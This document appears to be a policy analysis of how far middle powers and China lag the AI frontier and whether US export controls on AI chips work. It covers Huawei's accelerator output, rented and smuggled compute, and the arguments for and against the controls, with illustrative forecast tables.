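The baseline forecast assumes the country doubles its budget each year while the leader's grows 2.5-fold. After two years, the leader has 31 times as many chips as the country, up from 20 times, and the lag is 24 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

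| Input changed | Lag after two years | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24 months | |
| Chips: no new ones for two years | 35 months | +12 |
| Chips: twice as many as planned | 20 months | −4 |
| Staff: many leave, so u is 0.3 and methods are a year old | 30 months | +6 |
| Staff: as good as the leader's | 18 months | −6 |
| Budget: stays flat | 31 months | +7 |
| Budget: grows fourfold each year | 16 months | −7 |
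| Open weights: adapts the best open model | 9 months | −15 |

Access to open weights changes the result most. The nine-month lag combines the six-month open-weight lag on Epoch AI's stricter test with an assumed three months for adapting the model. But this lag is for the model the country has, while the other rows describe the model it can make. If Chinese and American developers stopped releasing weights, the country's lag would gradually rise to 24 months. A forecast should give both numbers, because their average would describe neither situation.

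When a country trains a model from scratch, losing access to new chips sets it back the most. Doubling its number of chips helps surprisingly little, saving less than four months. Bringing its staff up to the leader's standard helps as much as nearly tripling its chips, and would probably cost far less.

These results depend on the ranges chosen for each input, and the formula may be too pessimistic. Motif trained its model on about 700 accelerators, while the leader had 200,000. If we assume Motif's staff were as good as anyone's, the formula gives a lag of over 29 months, but the rough estimate above was under 20. Motif may have benefited from things the formula leaves out, such as data written by other companies' models. Forecasters should trust the ranking of the inputs more than the number of months.

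### What could widen or narrow the gap

The evaluator METR (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

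This could widen gaps because the leading companies can use their newest models first, a possibility Pilz and colleagues raised in 2023. But METR's estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Measuring the lag in months could hide much of this widening. In the baseline forecast, the middle power reaches roughly today's frontier in two years, so it will then be about two years behind however fast the leaders move. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, the country will be about 28 points behind. If the frontier's pace doubles and the country's doesn't, it will be 56 points behind, but the lag will still be two years. Forecasts should therefore give the gap in points as well as in time.

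Progress at the frontier shows early signs of speeding up. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with the 168 expected from the trend. That is at the upper edge of the trend's expected range, so it may reflect one unusually good model rather than a faster trend. By then, other companies' models had been at Kimi K3's level for eight months. Unless a newer Chinese model has passed Kimi K3, China's lag has grown back to about its long-run average.

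Open publication and falling costs help countries catch up. SK Telecom's second model drew on published Chinese methods, and anyone can download Kimi K3. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability also falls by about three-quarters a year, which is known as the access effect. But the most advanced companies share much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

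Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends largely on whether followers get the leaders' research agents as well as their published results. If strong agents reach everyone within a few months, through open weights or paid access, followers' research will speed up too, and they will find it easier to keep their lag constant. If the leaders keep their best agents to themselves for a year, their research will speed up first, and the score gap will grow even as the cost of matching last year's model keeps falling.

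## Whether export controls on AI chips work

China's best models trail the American frontier by several months. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the chips that Chinese developers would need to close that gap. Judging whether the restrictions work means comparing what China has with what it would have had without them, and nobody can observe the latter.

### The missing comparison

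For anything that can be measured, such as the number of accelerators in China,

effect of the controls = amount without controls − amount with controls

An analyst can count the chips China has but must estimate the rest. The answer can also differ for each of five quantities:

- how many accelerators Chinese companies can use
- how good each accelerator is
- what a unit of compute costs them, including electricity and programmers' time
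- how far their models lag
- how many customers they can serve

A ban could sharply reduce the number of chips in China and hardly change how many people abroad use Chinese models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about four months of the frontier in July 2026. That doesn't show that the export controls failed, because Moonshot might have trained a better model with more chips. In the previous section's formula, a factor of ten in effective compute is worth a year of lag, so cutting a developer's compute to a third adds almost six months (12 × log₁₀ 3 = 5.7). A Chinese lag of seven months could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they increased the lag from one month to seven.

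Kimi K3 is also weak evidence that China can do without American chips. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these chips were vital in training the model.

A large compute gap is equally poor evidence that the controls succeeded. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. That leaves 18% for all other countries, including Japan, South Korea and those in Europe, which could buy Nvidia's chips all along. American companies have spent far more, so China would probably be well behind in compute even without the controls.

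### The rules since October 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips, and licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system, which the next administration dropped in May |
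| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20, reversed after three months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres anywhere |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes and revises the original rule, which judged a chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded to the original rule with the H800, a chip with slower links that DeepSeek used to train V3. The 2023 revision ended H800 sales, and Nvidia then made the H20 to fit the new limits. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's calculating speed.

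The memory rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), came so late and with so much warning that Chinese buyers had time to build up the stockpile of Korean memory described earlier. The next rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have controlled chip exports worldwide and the weights of certain closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The administration also stopped sales of the H20 in April and let them resume in July (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

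The biggest relaxation of the controls is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials presumed they would refuse a licence for a chip as powerful as the H200. Now they decide case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. An H200 does about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,800. Nvidia's Blackwell B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so it scores 54,000. That is over the limit, as is its bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

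The seller must also show that American customers won't have to wait, and it can't ship China more than half as many chips as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

US export licences led to few chip deliveries to China. By May, the Commerce Department had licensed almost 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026). But in July the official in charge told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August Beijing was issuing its own import licences, also case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

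Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number licensed by May. Nvidia is still allowed to apply to sell H200s and weaker chips to China.

The November rule deals with chips that never enter China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. SK Telecom used 512 B200s to train A.X K2, so a Chinese company renting a similar cluster would be well over the limit.

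Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American buyers. It formally removes the 2025 control on model weights, although the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that the department could restrict a model without that control.

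Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences to buy chips since 2023. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that after the government dropped the 2025 system, the industry was unsure whether this requirement still applied, until guidance in May 2026 confirmed that it did. The requirement did not cover renting chips owned by others, which became a major source of compute.

### What Huawei makes

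Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch added up the number of chips that each source of memory could support, because memory has been the main limit on production. The last column converts the chips into H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.76 and either version of the 950 as 0.5.

| Chip, 2026 | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
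|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 862,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000, which is under 4% of what Nvidia will ship this year, or at most 6% allowing for uncertainty. About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and those chips provide 43% of the total computing power.

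These estimates help explain why an earlier forecast was too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were nearly right about how many chips Chinese HBM would support, but they regarded slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei designed half of this year's chips around it. The 950PR, which uses the slower memory, moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt, because that stage needs more calculation and less memory traffic than writing the answer.

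Quality and cost are harder to summarise in one number. In 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's 950DT has about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At an assumed price of $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, it does less than a third as much 4-bit calculation per dollar as the B300. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar at those prices, so a company that mainly generates long answers may lose much less by buying the 950DT.

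Some Chinese provinces also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips, according to Wccftech. Local governments therefore bear part of the extra cost, and that part doesn't show up in the developers' accounts.

China's memory production will probably improve sooner than its processor production. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

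Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

### The data centre at Horinger

Satellite pictures provide a separate check on such estimates. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on each building and used the units' type and size to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for AI servers. Water vapour over the cooling towers and fans blurred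 by motion showed which buildings were running.

The satellite pictures of Horinger don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened, and estimated that there are 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Together these provide about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much, so Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, a widely quoted figure. The uncertainty about Horinger alone means the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

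The 7% figure compares two sites, Horinger and Colossus 2, rather than two countries, and Huawei could have built a larger site. It had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At a single site, those chips would provide roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 60% of Colossus 2's capacity, but Huawei spreads them among many customers. Horinger is better evidence of the largest single training run that Huawei's own sites could support. The gap in training capacity may persist, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

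### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026. According to Parekh, the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, and Chinese developers then increasingly turned to renting computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that they can remotely use about a million H100-equivalents abroad this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast was published in October, before the new rule. If its figure for this year is right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than Huawei will make.

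We can roughly estimate the controls' effect. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. In the table, we assume different shares of these that Chinese companies would have bought without restrictions. With the restrictions, we estimate that they get about 1 million from Huawei and licensed imports, or 2 million if rented chips count.

| Share of Nvidia's output China would have bought | Compute without controls | Reduction, chips in China | Reduction, including rented chips |
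|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 57% | 13% |
| 20% | 4.6 million | 78% | 57% |
| 30% | 6.9 million | 86% | 71% |

This estimate is crude. It leaves out this year's smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers, treats all the rented chips as new this year, and ignores what Huawei would have sold in a free market. It also counts Beijing's own import limits as an effect of American policy. But the controls have probably deprived Chinese companies of a good deal of compute, and until this November renting chips made the loss much smaller than it would appear from a count of chips in China.

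### DeepSeek and the Ascend

DeepSeek has had difficulty replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Western chips still handled most user requests to DeepSeek.

By December 2026, DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. "Substantial" could mean 20% or 80%, and Flash is presumably one of DeepSeek's lighter models. Still, this is real progress in using Huawei's chips at scale, and the published code will help other companies do the same.

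Whether Chinese chips are good enough for training is less settled. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. In an analysis of China's chips, Epoch AI expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost.

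### When output doubles on a stockpile

Rising output is easy to misread if it depends on a finite stock of imports. Suppose a country has enough foreign memory in storage for 900,000 accelerators and can't buy any more. Its own memory factories double their output every year. The figures are in thousands of chips.

| Year | Using stored memory | Using domestic memory | Total | Total with unlimited foreign memory | Output lost |
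|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 4,000 | 80% |

Output doubles in year 2, and newspapers report that the ban has failed. When output halves in year 3, they could report that the ban has worked. Neither change reflects what the country can make on its own, which doubles every year. The share of chips with domestic memory rises from 25% to 100% in the same year that output halves, so a rising domestic share could accompany the worst shortage.

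Huawei's output is also nearly doubling this year, and Epoch AI expects its stockpile of foreign memory to run out. But Huawei depends less on its stockpile than the invented country does, because of the 950PR chip. To keep its computing power from falling without any foreign memory, Huawei would have to raise its output of 950-series chips from about 1.07 million to 1.72 million and use Chinese memory in all of them, either HBM or a slower type. Huawei's 2027 production will be much better evidence about the memory controls than its 2026 production.

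### The argument that controls buy time

Supporters of the controls assume that the hardest parts take longest to copy. China needed more than 20 years to put its own engines in its main fighters, and it still can't make an advanced lithography machine. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of improving its chips.

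Critics can reply that Huawei doesn't have to copy a part if it can design around it. It did this with the 950PR's memory, and it plans to link 8,192 chips into one system to make up for each chip's lower speed. These methods work for some tasks, but chips at opposite ends of such a system have to share busy connections, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system runs.

The next premise is that American controls, rather than Chinese choices, cause the shortage. The best evidence is that Chinese buyers rushed to buy millions of memory stacks before the 2024 rule took effect, and that Beijing later asked Washington in trade talks to relax the memory controls. Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests that the memory controls were hurting China most.

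China's shortage of AI chips in 2026 is partly its own government's decision, and the H200 is the best example. The US offered licences for hundreds of thousands of H200s, but the Chinese government let few in. If the 880,000 licensed chips were all H200s, they would have added as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

Supporters also disagree with one another about how large the gap is. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures, that increase would take Huawei far past Nvidia's current output. The Council's claim holds only for chips with Chinese HBM, whose output would rise from 120,000 H100-equivalents to 12 million. The Council more defensibly estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself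 until 2028 or 2029.

Finally, the extra time has to be useful. It could be very useful if AI speeds up AI research, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests, because an early lead would then help produce a later one. It is less useful if Chinese models spread anyway. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and clouds around the world give Chinese models a way to reach customers. Parekh notes that Chinese models led token use this year on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Controls on chips going to China can do little about this, since anyone with Nvidia chips can download the weights.

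### The argument that controls speed up substitution

Opponents first argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

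Supporters answer that Beijing would have protected the market anyway. It has import licences and electricity subsidies for this purpose, and when Washington relaxed its rule, Chinese officials kept the market closed. That is strong evidence about 2026 but weaker about 2022, because by 2026 Beijing had watched Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within three months, and any government might have decided not to rely on such a supplier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' change of direction both to the constraints and to Beijing's policy, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

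The second claim is that a captive market improves a supplier's skill as well as its sales. India's missile development, which had a captive customer, supports this. Something similar may be happening with Huawei's software. Developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead and find faults in the software, which the company can fix in the next version. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage.

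However, more customers do little to increase the supply of memory in the short run. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can finish, extra demand raises its prices and profits but doesn't produce more HBM this year. Because a lack of buyers was never the obstacle in memory, the controls have probably sped up substitution more in software than in memory.

The last claim is that faster substitution eventually outweighs the imports lost in the meantime. Say that domestic output starts at D and multiplies by p each year with controls but only by q without them, and that without controls the country would also import I each year. Domestic output under controls is the larger total in year t if

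D × p^(t−1) > I + D × q^(t−1)

The table uses invented values in millions of H100-equivalents: D is 0.5, I is 2 and q is 1.5.

| Year | No controls | Controls, output doubles yearly | Controls, output grows 70% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 16.0 | 7.1 |

If the controls raise growth from 50% to 100%, the country gets more new compute each year from year 4 than it would have without them, and more in total by year 6. If they raise growth only to 70%, it gets more each year from year 6 and more in total by year 8. All these dates would be later if imports grew every year, as they probably would.

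Someone who thinks the next three years of AI matter most should favour controls in either case, and someone worried about 2035 might oppose them. Much of the dispute is about p and q. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's output of AI chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will nearly triple each year until 2028, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown in an open market.

SemiAnalysis proposes approving more powerful chips only once China can make equivalents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*. Under this compromise between selling everything and selling nothing, American sales would take customers from Huawei without giving Chinese developers much they couldn't get at home. "At scale" is hard to judge, but the January rule came too early by this standard, because the H200 is about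 twice as fast as the Ascend 950 and Huawei can't make enough of either version of the 950 to meet Chinese demand.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

| Measure | What it shows about China | What it suggests about the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content | The 950PR's processor and memory are probably both Chinese | They are failing |
| Skill | Chinese firms can design around missing parts and serve large models, but have trouble training on Ascends | They slow China down but also teach |
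| Denial, tomorrow | Ascends keep running, but rented chips can stop | They have a lot of force left |
| Denial, two years | Memory and processor factories can run on equipment they already have | Their effect depends on spare parts and Chinese HBM |
| Denial, next generation | No advanced lithography of its own before 2030 | They still work where copying is slowest |

If officials looked only at domestic content, they might drop the controls just as the stockpile ran out. They might also keep every rule unchanged and overlook how much compute Chinese companies were renting in Malaysia if they considered only the missing lithography machines.

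How well the controls work also depends on how strictly governments enforce them. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American equipment controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up. In 2026 the official who oversees the controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Because the controls of the past four years had large gaps, their results can't show what strict controls would do. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects future policy to fall somewhere between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in negotiations with Beijing.

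The February deadline for foreign data centres could be the best test so far. If Washington refuses most of the licences and the data centres comply, Chinese companies could lose access to around a million H100-equivalents within weeks, more than Huawei makes in a year. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. If Chinese models fell a year or more behind the frontier by late 2027, that would be good evidence that foreign chips had kept them close to it.

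Even that test will be hard to interpret, because American developers began blocking distillation much more aggressively in September. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that losing distillation completely could lengthen the lag to nine months, from between three and six. If the lag reaches nine months, it won't be obvious whether a shortage of chips or the loss of Claude's answers caused it.
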